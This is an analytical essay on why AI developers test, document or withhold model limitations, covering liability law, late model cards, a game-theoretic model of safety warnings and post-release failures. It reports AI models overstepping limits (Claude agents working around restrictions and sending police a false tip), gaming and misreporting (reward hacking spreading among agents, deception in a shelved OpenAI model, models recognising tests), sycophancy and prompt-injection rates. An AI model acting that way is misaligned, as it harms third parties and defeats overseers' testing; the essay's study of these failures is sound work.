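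A model card is closer to the security checks that companies run before a breach. Courts rarely treat these checks as confidential, so if fear of disclosure is enough to make companies avoid looking for problems, they should often do so here. Most interviewees thought this danger was more theoretical than real, because a company gains far more from preventing a breach than from avoiding an awkward document. But some lawyers toned down the wording of the reports. One described a report full of red warnings as "a plaintiff's dream" and told the investigators to leave it in draft.

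AI developers probably have even stronger reasons to test and keep the results. They use the results to choose between versions of a model and to train the next one, and would find it hard to improve a model if results were only reported orally. Automated tests also leave logs unless somebody deletes them. The evidence from cybersecurity therefore suggests that lawyers are more likely to soften a description of a known failure, or discourage a written analysis of an accident, than to stop routine testing.

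Lawyers who got much of their work through cyber insurers were particularly likely to insist on having no report, but insurers could also encourage reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers of AI agents encourage or require a structured technical report before settling a major claim, which would give a company that wanted its claim paid a reason to write down what happened.

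### When ignorance is no defence

The main argument against avoiding tests to limit liability is that the duty to warn also covers dangers a company should have known about. A developer that avoids a test can still lose the lawsuit, and it will have missed the chance to fix the failure.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a flaw that would lead to $10 million in claims. A test costs $200,000, and fixing the flaw would cost $4 million. Testing, and fixing the flaw if it exists, would cost $2.2 million on average. A developer that doesn't test avoids those costs but has to pay the claims if the flaw exists and a court decides that the developer should have known about it. Testing is cheaper on average if the chance of that decision, when the flaw exists, is above 44%. If the fix cost only $1 million, the threshold would be 14%.

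Courts are most likely to reach that decision if the test was cheap and competitors were already running it, as with the identity-term test for toxicity scores. A developer that skipped such a test would have trouble explaining why, and an expert could run the test in front of the jury.

That last possibility makes ignorance riskier for AI developers than for most manufacturers. If a developer has kept an old model, somebody can run the missing test on it years later, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it tested GPT-4o on longer conversations. The result may not settle the case. The plaintiff needs access to the right version, with the instructions and safeguards used at the time, and must also show that a reasonable developer would have thought of the test, which is easy to believe in hindsight.

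For rare failures, a court may be unable to tell what reasonable testing would have shown. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a developer that tested 10,000 would have had only about a 10% chance of seeing it. Plaintiffs in civil cases normally have to show that their claims are more likely than not to be true. They could argue that the developer should have tested 100,000 conversations, which gives a 63% chance, but there is no agreed standard for how much testing is enough. If the failure also depends on an unusual combination of circumstances, the developer can say it would have tested other things first.

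Ignorance also helps a developer avoid punitive damages, where actual knowledge matters most. *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a guide for practitioners (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026), describes how plaintiffs use internal design discussions, test data and early drafts of safety language to tell jurors that a company knew people would trust its product and "chose speed to market over safety". Without such records, plaintiffs have to argue that the company should have known, which is less damaging.

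Deliberately avoiding a test can also create legal risk for a developer. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that defendants count as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. Courts might not apply the same rule to punitive damages over a chatbot, but an email telling staff not to run a test because of what it would show could be worse for a developer than the test result. There would be no such email if the developer had never thought of the test or had simply given it low priority.

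European law puts more of this uncertainty on the company. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues, 2026) explains that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, courts presume that a product was defective if the defendant disobeys an order to disclose evidence. Courts can also make presumptions in the plaintiff's favour in cases of "scientific and technical complexity". The defendant can rebut these presumptions, but a developer that never tested its model would have little evidence for a rebuttal.

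## How competition between developers affects what is documented

Critics of AI companies often blame competition between developers for skipped tests and model cards that lack detail. That explanation combines three separate effects. A developer that chooses a launch date with rivals in mind has less time to test the model and write up the results. A developer that admits failures may lose customers to a rival that admits less. And a developer that reports what its model can do may show a rival how far it has come, which could prompt the rival to speed up.

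These three pressures lead to different gaps in documentation. When developers lack time, they mostly publish model cards late and leave limitations untested. When they fear losing customers, they withhold limitations they already know about, because admitting them could reduce sales. Fear of informing rivals mainly affects what developers document about dangerous capabilities, because a warning that a model can break into banks also shows competitors how good it is, while a warning that it gives wrong medication doses in Thai does not.

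### Cards that came late or not at all

Several leading developers published model cards late, kept them very short or published none for models they released in 2025 and 2026. The dates for the two Grok cards come from the cards themselves, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

| Release | What happened to the card | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research, February 2025 | Published 22 days later | None for the delay; OpenAI said it had tested rigorously |
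| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | Short card 22 days later, fuller version on 28 April | The release was "experimental" |
| Meta's Llama 4, April 2025 | Brief, with little detail | None reported |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025 | OpenAI said it would not publish one | "Not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | Dated 20 August, six weeks later | None reported |
| xAI's Grok 4.20, public beta from 17 February 2026 | Dated 7 April, seven weeks later | None in the card |

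Outsiders, rather than the companies themselves, blamed competition or a lack of time. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who accused companies of releasing models too quickly in a "competitive rush to dominate the field". When Google's model card appeared, Bankston called it "meager" and part of a race to the bottom, according to Fortune. Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was inaccurate. Bankston was guessing at the companies' motives, but their silence also proves little, because they have obvious reasons not to admit that they are rushing.

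Google's explanation is the most detailed. Tulsee Doshi, a senior product director for Gemini, said in early April 2025 that Google releases experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback, and publishes a model card at the full launch. TIME points out that Google had opened the model to its hundreds of millions of free users days earlier, saying it wanted to get the model into "more people's hands asap".

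Doshi also said that Google had already run its safety tests. If so, a lack of testing time can't have caused the delay, and Google withheld any failures the tests had found for 22 days, even if only because nobody had finished writing them up. Google gave the model to the UK government's AI Security Institute for outside testing only after the release.

The later card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025, version of 9 May), reports that the model had reached an alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google sets these thresholds well below the level it considers dangerous, so this was an early warning, and the company said it was responding by testing more often. It also said it would publish a detailed technical report only once the whole 2.5 series was generally available. According to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025),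 a longer report seems to have appeared in late June.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because the model was not at the frontier, a spokesperson told TechCrunch (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI also pointed out that its reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. This fits the pledge that OpenAI, Google and others made at the White House in 2023, which covered only models more powerful than the best then available. But OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 for programming, and a software firm needs to know how its coding model fails whether or not a better one exists.

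xAI said it had evaluated Grok 4 internally but gave no details, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reports. The card that followed was the company's first, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, so xAI may simply have had no routine for producing one.

xAI's card for Grok 4.20 is eight pages long and includes results that would have been useful when the beta opened in February. In a standard test of AI agents, attacks that hid instructions in the material the agent was reading succeeded 33% of the time. A firm that connected the model to its email at the start of the beta would have had to wait seven weeks for that figure. xAI also found that the model had become easier to misuse through its system prompt, the standing instructions that a downstream developer writes. The violation rate under such instructions was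 32%, up from 20% for Grok 4.1. Despite the delay, the card refers readers to the wrong table for its honesty results.

Delays like these matter more as models are replaced faster. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes OpenAI's schedule that autumn: GPT-6 Astra in early September, two smaller models later that month, and GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. At that pace, a card published six weeks late would come out at about the same time as the next model.

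### One week to test GPT-4o

The most direct account of a launch date limiting the time for tests is from 2024. GPT-4o was the first big model to go through OpenAI's new protocol for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or hacking. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that the safety team felt pressure to rush the protocol to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Testers completed the evaluations in a single week, and the company had sent out invitations to a launch party before testing began.

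A member of the testing team gave a milder account, saying that a week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the results had been alarming, OpenAI would have launched an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. But OpenAI had to warn its safety advisers that they would have little time to study the results, and the team member concluded, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it had committed to allowing more time in future.

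OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports that more than 100 outside testers worked on the model from early March until late June 2024, more than a month after its launch. In the last of four phases, they used the full iPhone app, the closest they came to an ordinary user's experience. Some of the testing after the launch may have concerned features that OpenAI had not yet released, because it held back some multimedia functions at first.

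The single week of testing is good evidence that a deadline can shape testing, but it does little to explain the failures at issue in the Raine case. The shortened tests covered catastrophic risks, and nothing in the story suggests that OpenAI had planned to test long conversations about self-harm but ran out of time. The story also doesn't link the launch date to any competitor, although the Raines allege that Altman moved the launch forward to get ahead of a Google announcement.

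### Customers who can go to a rival

Whether a developer loses sales by publishing its model's failures depends partly on what customers assume about developers that publish none. Competition matters because customers who are put off can switch to another developer. Suppose two developers with equally good models have 50 customers each. If only one publishes its model's failures, ten of its customers move to the other, leaving it with 40 customers and its competitor with 60. If both publish, nobody has a reason to switch, and six new customers who had been wary of AI sign up, three with each developer, so each has 53.

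Both developers would prefer that both publish their models' limitations, since each would then have 53 customers instead of the 50 it has when neither publishes. But each stays silent, because silence gets it 60 customers instead of 53 if its rival publishes, and 50 instead of 40 if its rival doesn't.

The result reverses if the ten customers distrust silence and move to the developer that published. A developer that publishes then gets 60 customers instead of 50 if its rival stays silent, and 53 instead of 40 if its rival also publishes. Competition can therefore push developers to disclose more or less, depending on whether customers reward disclosure or silence.

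Developers rarely report failures in a way that lets customers compare rival models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro card lists the model's benchmark scores next to those of five rival models, including several tests on which a rival scored higher. For safety, it compares Gemini only with an older Gemini model. xAI's safety tables for Grok 4.20 likewise include only earlier Grok models. Anyone can look up benchmark scores on public leaderboards, so Google had little to gain by leaving out the lower ones. Without shared safety tests, a developer is less likely to lose customers over a bad safety result or win them with a good one.

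Companies that sell several developers' models have different incentives from the developers themselves. On its *Grok 4* page, Microsoft tells business customers that its own evaluations found the model less aligned than others it offers directly, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety tests. xAI would have had reason to fear such a comparison, but Microsoft has less to lose because a customer who is put off Grok will probably choose another model from its catalogue.

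Business customers may reward openness. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four companies that sell mainly to businesses score on average about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they build their models. But this information isn't about limitations, and companies that were already open may find it easier to sell to businesses.

Customers might count missing documentation against a supplier. After a change to Grok's instructions led to offensive output in July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that xAI would have to do much better if it expected developers to build on its models, and added that Grok 4 didn't even have a model card. The missing card was the lesser complaint, but Willison treated it as a reason to distrust xAI.

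### When a warning tells rivals too much

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a programme to help defenders fix the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses the episode to introduce a mathematical model in which a truthful warning helps defenders but may also lead a competitor to speed up.

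In the model, one laboratory tests its system and may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. The laboratory also knows whether it has reached a technical milestone, and Ding calls it "advanced" if it has. If it finds evidence, it can publish a warning or stay silent. Publishing gives the laboratory a benefit, *b*, mainly because defenders can then reduce the risk of an accident that would hurt everyone in the industry. Publishing also has a cost, which includes, for example, checking the evidence and removing sensitive details. This cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, *C*.

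A rival laboratory sees only whether there is a warning, and decides whether to bring forward its next investment. A confirmed danger makes rushing riskier for the rival too, so speeding up pays only if the other laboratory is likely enough to be advanced. Four more quantities complete the model:

- *q* is the share of laboratories with dangerous findings that are advanced.
- *u* is the probability of facing an advanced laboratory at which the rival is indifferent about speeding up.
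- *K*_H is what an advanced laboratory loses if the rival speeds up.
- *K*_L is what a less advanced laboratory loses, which is smaller because it has less of a lead to protect.

Suppose a rival speeds up after a share *x* of a laboratory's published warnings, and the laboratory loses *K* each time. Its expected loss from publishing a warning is then *K* × *x*. If publishing brings a benefit *b*, the laboratory publishes when the cost is below *b* − *K* × *x*. If costs are spread evenly between zero and *C*, the share of findings it reports is (*b* − *K* × *x*)/*C*.

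When *q* is no higher than *u*, the rival never speeds up. When *q* is higher, Ding shows that *x* equals *b*/*b*†, or 1 if *b* is above *b*†, where

*b*† = *K*_H + (1 − *q*) × *u* × (*K*_H − *K*_L)/(*q* − *u*)

Suppose *q* is 0.6, *u* is 0.5, the benefit is 3.5, the maximum cost is 10, and the loss is 3 for advanced laboratories and 1 for the others. Then *b*† is 3 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 2)/0.1, which is 7, and the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. Advanced laboratories report (3.5 − 1.5)/10, or 20%, of their dangerous findings, and the others report 30%. If the rival never responded, both groups would report 35%.

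The rival speeds up after half of the warnings because its response affects which laboratories report. Out of 100 dangerous findings, 60 belong to advanced laboratories. If the rival never sped up, 60% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and it would benefit from speeding up. If it always sped up, advanced laboratories would report only 5% of their findings and the others 25%, so fewer than a quarter of warnings would come from advanced laboratories and speeding up would be a mistake. When it speeds up after half of the warnings, each group sends 12, so the rival does equally well whether or not it speeds up.

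Fear of the rival therefore removes 11 of the 35 warnings that defenders would otherwise have received, and the laboratories with the most advanced systems are the least likely to issue warnings. If publicity or a subsidy raises the benefit of disclosure from 3.5 to 5, the number of warnings rises from 24 to about 34, but the rival speeds up after about 24 of them (71%) instead of 12. Someone looking only at the warnings would miss this, because half of them would still come from advanced laboratories.

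A confidential channel to defenders works better in the model. Suppose a private report is worth 3.2 to the laboratory, slightly less than a public warning because it reaches fewer defenders. Advanced laboratories then send some of their reports privately, and the rival speeds up after only 10% of public warnings. Altogether, defenders hear about nearly 33 of the 100 findings.

Ding also finds that warnings make everyone safer on balance if a laboratory's only reward for issuing them is a lower risk of accidents, since it would otherwise not accept the drawbacks. This is no longer guaranteed when the laboratory also benefits from the publicity. If OpenAI's chief executive was right about the marketing value of the Mythos Preview announcement, that warning isn't guaranteed to have made everyone safer.

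This argument is theoretical, and its numbers are not based on data. Ding assumes two laboratories, warnings that are always true, and a rival that would keep to its schedule if it heard nothing. The rival must also still be able to catch up. If the advanced laboratory's lead were too large, news of it would discourage the rival, which would give advanced laboratories a reason to publish more. Real announcements also reveal performance directly. Anthropic published benchmark results for Mythos Preview along with its warning, so competitors did not have to infer its progress from the danger alone.

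There is little evidence that rivals respond to such signals. OpenAI expanded its own programme for giving defenders access to its models a week after Anthropic's announcement, but Ding acknowledges that one can't tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. A clearer example is OpenAI's report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the motion of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

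For most model cards the third effect should be weak. Once a model is on sale, a rival can buy access and measure its abilities, so the card reveals little that the rival couldn't find out anyway. The effect should be strongest for models that a company has not yet released, which don't normally have cards. But Anthropic has published more about such models than the theory would suggest. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that, besides Mythos Preview, the company's risk report of August 2026 covered another unreleased system.

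### Leaders that disclose, and a launch that OpenAI called off

Racing alone evidently doesn't determine what companies write, because OpenAI and Anthropic documented unfavourable results even during a crowded launch week. In the first days of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models within about a week. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) collected 22 model and system cards shortly afterwards. Anthropic's were the longest on average, and GPT-6 Astra's was OpenAI's longest in the collection. The cards from that week also contain many of the unfavourable results described earlier.

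Leading companies can afford larger testing teams. A smaller competitor trying to match their release schedule may have to choose between releasing a new model and writing a thorough model card, so time pressure could affect smaller developers much more.

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar reports that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier models and more often went beyond what a task allowed (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

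This is strong evidence that a leading company will not always put the launch first. OpenAI ran tests whose results could be inconvenient, and acted on the results. Doing so probably hurt OpenAI less than it would have hurt a company that was behind, though, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and could go on selling it.

The decision is weaker evidence about documentation. A model that nobody can use doesn't need a system card, and when Jain explained the decision publicly, he named two tendencies but didn't say how often either occurred. Without the test results, outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short of the required standard, or whether OpenAI would have released one that came slightly closer. Jackson welcomed the decision but objected that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

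### Telling competition from indifference

A company that cares little about documentation will write little whether or not it has competitors. Most people who upload models to Hugging Face have no sales to protect and no launch date to meet, yet tens of thousands of them left the question about risks in the model card template unanswered. Blaming competition for a model card that says little requires some reason to think the developer would have written more without it.

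xAI published its card for Grok 4 six weeks late, but the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November, the day of the launch. xAI's next card in the table, for Grok 4.20, was late again. Google also published its card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day of release in November 2025 (Willison, 2025). Both companies launched new models that month and nothing suggests that competition had eased, so competitive pressure alone can't explain why cards were late in some months and on time in others.

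The amount of work involved may explain part of the difference. xAI described Grok 4.1 as an update and largely reused its Grok 4 tests. Outside pressure may also play a part. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked it to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable. Google published the model card for its next major model on time, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

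A developer that leaves gaps in its documentation because it is rushing to launch should fill them afterwards. Google partly did so, adding a 17-page version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro card and later a technical report. But the same sentence about "general limitations of foundation models, such as hallucinations" was in the "Known Limitations" section of that card in May 2025 and of the Gemini 3.8 Flash card in September 2026. Google had enough time in those 16 months to write a better one. Google may have kept the sentence for fear of losing customers, or out of indifference.

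Private disclosures could show whether a company publishes little about its models' limitations out of fear or indifference. A company that fears its rivals or bad publicity should still be willing to give a large customer detailed failure rates under a confidentiality agreement, while an indifferent company would have none to give. The start-up that Tang and colleagues interviewed tested much more thoroughly for individual clients than for its public releases, so it could document failures and did so when a client was paying.

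A company can also often spend money to make time for testing, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o when it booked evaluators before the model was ready. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the lawmakers who signed the letter to Google, asked how much of the company's investment goes into public safety and how much into computing power. Staffing figures would help to answer that, and internal launch schedules would be even more useful. If a schedule showed that a company cancelled a planned test in the week a competitor announced a model, it would be hard to attribute the cancellation to indifference. Plaintiffs may eventually obtain such records through discovery.

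## How behaviours come to light only after release

A developer with no rivals, no lawsuits and plenty of time would still miss some failures, because some behaviour appears only in conditions that nobody has set up yet. But a reasonable test before release would have caught several of the best-known failures that were found later.

People often call such surprises "emergent", a word that has another meaning in AI research. Wei and colleagues used it in 2022 for abilities that small models lack and larger ones have, such as arithmetic with long numbers, which seemed to appear abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of getting all five digits of an answer right rises from 3% to 59%, so steady improvement looks sudden. That dispute is about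 differences between models, whereas a surprise after release concerns a single finished model.

A behaviour may stay hidden until after release because it is rare or appears only in long conversations, with particular users or among several agents. It may also appear only after somebody changes the model's prompts, tools or training. Testers may miss other behaviours because the model acts differently when it recognises a test.

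### Rare behaviour

A failure that occurs once in a million conversations will probably not appear in a test of ten thousand and then appear daily in a popular chatbot. Some incidents that Anthropic investigated in the summer of 2026 look at first like an example. Claude models working on hacking exercises had taken offensive actions in an environment that was not a simulation. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, and one from January came to light only in August.

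Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but that rate is a poor guide to how the models behave during a hacking exercise. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) told Claude Mythos 5 to carry one out in a test, asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations.

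At that rate, ten runs would give about a 90% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. It was rare across everything people do with Claude but common in one setting, so anyone who had tried that setting would have found it with little effort. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges that earlier system cards had already described the two alignment problems behind the summer's incidents. A careful reader of those cards could have known about the problems, though perhaps not that they would affect outside organizations.

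A failure that is rare in every setting anyone can think of gives the developer a much better excuse.

### Long conversations and particular users

Most tests are short exchanges with an invented user. Some failures appear only in conversations that go on for hours, or with users who are lonely, ill or easily persuaded. GPT-4o, for example, scored much lower on handling self-harm requests in conversations of several turns than on single messages.

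The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how a fault can reach users, although its sycophancy was obvious within days. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Reward signals are the scores that training uses to make some answers more likely than others. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

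OpenAI checked the update in four ways:

- Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
- Experienced staff tried the model by hand.
- Safety tests looked mostly for harm that a malicious user could do, and flattery isn't that kind of harm.
- A trial with a small number of users recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers, and how they used the model.

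The trial had a weakness that seems clear in hindsight. It judged the model partly by thumbs-up ratings, which had also helped to train it, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to do well. Some staff who had tried the model by hand were uneasy about its tone and style, but the numbers were favourable. OpenAI launched it because the users in the trial liked it, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

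OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A company can withdraw a model this quickly only if it runs the model on its own servers.

OpenAI could have found the flattery before release with a simple test, such as asking the model the same question twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions, and checking whether the answer followed the opinion. Its published rules for model behaviour already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but it had no test for it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had published tests of this sort in 2023. They had also found that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, which was a reason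 to be wary of using thumbs-up ratings as a reward in training.

Developers find it harder to test how months of flattery affect somebody who depends on the model. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". OpenAI also wrote that it hadn't seen as many people seeking deeply personal advice even a year earlier. A developer can recruit volunteers and follow them for a month before a launch, but it can't easily reproduce a year of reliance or test a use that hardly exists yet.

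### New prompts, tools and training

Developers rarely test a model in the same set-up that their customers use. A downstream developer writes new standing instructions and connects the model to email, a web browser or a payment system. If a customer can switch 20 tools on or off, more than a million combinations are possible, and nobody will test them all. But testing each tool alone and each pair together takes only 210 set-ups, and a developer can begin with the tools that would do the most damage if something went wrong.

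Customers may also fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples), and this can change more than they intend. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting model gave harmful answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about a fifth of the time.

Anthropic's own staff had some surprises with tools. On 9 October 2026 the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of action by Claude models on real websites and servers:

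- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form when it should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages

Some of the cases involved US federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, and that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

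The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model on sale since October 2025. Anthropic had set it to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026 it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, though the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

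Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on the Wednesday before the report came out, 81 days after the model sent it. The police then found it in their records, marked as spam, and determined that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. They called the 81-day delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

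A developer could have tested for this without involving the police by copying a few websites onto its own machines, including forms that ask for facts the model doesn't have, and counting how often the model makes them up. When companies sell agents to fill in forms, it is easy to imagine an agent filling one in with invented information, even if nobody would have predicted a false murder tip. In Anthropic's defence, few customers would tell a model to make up tasks on random pages, so a sensible testing team might have given this set-up low priority. The missing instruction was also a human mistake. Even so, the general failure seems to have been foreseeable but untested.

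If Anthropic kept a transcript of the run, it had a record of the failure from the first day, but the record was of little use until a person or program flagged it. Developers now generate far more transcripts than their staff can read, so they rely heavily on automated monitoring to find failures. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these".

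Anthropic describes most of the October cases as "persistence", meaning that when Claude couldn't complete a task, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Developers already knew about this tendency, which the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1 had reported a month earlier. The October report added examples from real websites.

Outside testers can sometimes check several versions of a model within days. SecureBio, an organization that studies biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI on 26 October 2026 in versions with different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that lacked the separate filters for dangerous biology and rarely refused requests to help evade screening. The versions with full safeguards always refused, so testing only those would have missed the problem. SecureBio delivered preliminary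 findings after four days. Before releasing the model on 17 November, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request.

### Several agents working together

Agents that share files or messages can influence one another, so a model that behaves well alone may behave badly in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded.

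Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which contained a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. Agents had instructions not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent either submitted correct code, which failed, or reported the problem, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer to pass the test. In most of the team experiments, agents could also open a file showing their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

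Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. The results below come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem | 7% |
| The problem, plus a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
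| An accepted cheat, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat, plus a warning from an honest teammate | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, plus the same warning | 82% |

Vaid concludes that agents that rarely cheat alone usually cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat. The second row complicates this for GPT-5.6 Luna, because one sentence about how acceptance worked was enough to make many lone agents cheat. When only the number of accepted cheats in the file varied, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%, a large effect but much smaller than the jump from 7% to 94%. The evidence of influence between agents is clearer for the older GPT-4.1, because its rate rose from 9% to 86%.

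The copying has two likely explanations. Agents may treat the word "accepted" as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. The teammate's code also shows them how to pass a test that can't be passed without cheating, which would explain why many agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected by the system.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours, without labels. One agent in each network always cheated. Where the honest agents said nothing, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new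 problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, so the habit seems mostly confined to a single conversation.

The experiments can't show how often this happens in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task contained a test that an honest agent could not pass. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In another 2026 study, Hu and colleagues found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A buyer therefore can't assume that one company's models are safer in teams.

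A developer could easily run a basic version of the test. Vaid took the problems from an existing benchmark and usually ran 84 agents in each condition, so comparing agents that see an accepted cheat with agents that don't takes 168 short sessions. But someone has to think of running the test, and how likely that is depends on when the model was released. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, few customers were running teams of agents, so OpenAI could reasonably say that this weakness was found only in use. That would be a weak explanation for a model released at the end of 2026, because at least three other studies that year found cheating spreading between agents, and OpenAI had itself noticed its agents communicating unexpectedly.

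### Tests that the model recognises

All testing relies on the assumption that a model will behave in use roughly as it did in the test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares the way this assumption can fail to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in cars detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. Volkswagen's engineers installed that software on purpose, but a language model could acquire a similar habit through training. The test results would then be misleading whether or not the model was conscious or had desires.

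In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding model is misaligned, in which case the model would deliberately write insecure code 1% of the time. The company runs 1,000 tests and finds no insecure code. A misaligned model would pass all of them with probability 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, so the company can be almost certain that its model is aligned.

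Now suppose that a misaligned model recognises 99% of the tests and behaves well in those. Only about ten of the 1,000 tests can then reveal the misalignment, and the model will pass all ten about 90% of the time. After the same perfect result, the company should still put the chance that its model is misaligned at 47%. If the model recognises every test, the chance stays at 50% however many tests the company runs.

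Recent models show signs of recognising tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated. OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra already had a section on "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test instead of the task. So the problem was known before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, even if nobody could say which failures it might be hiding.

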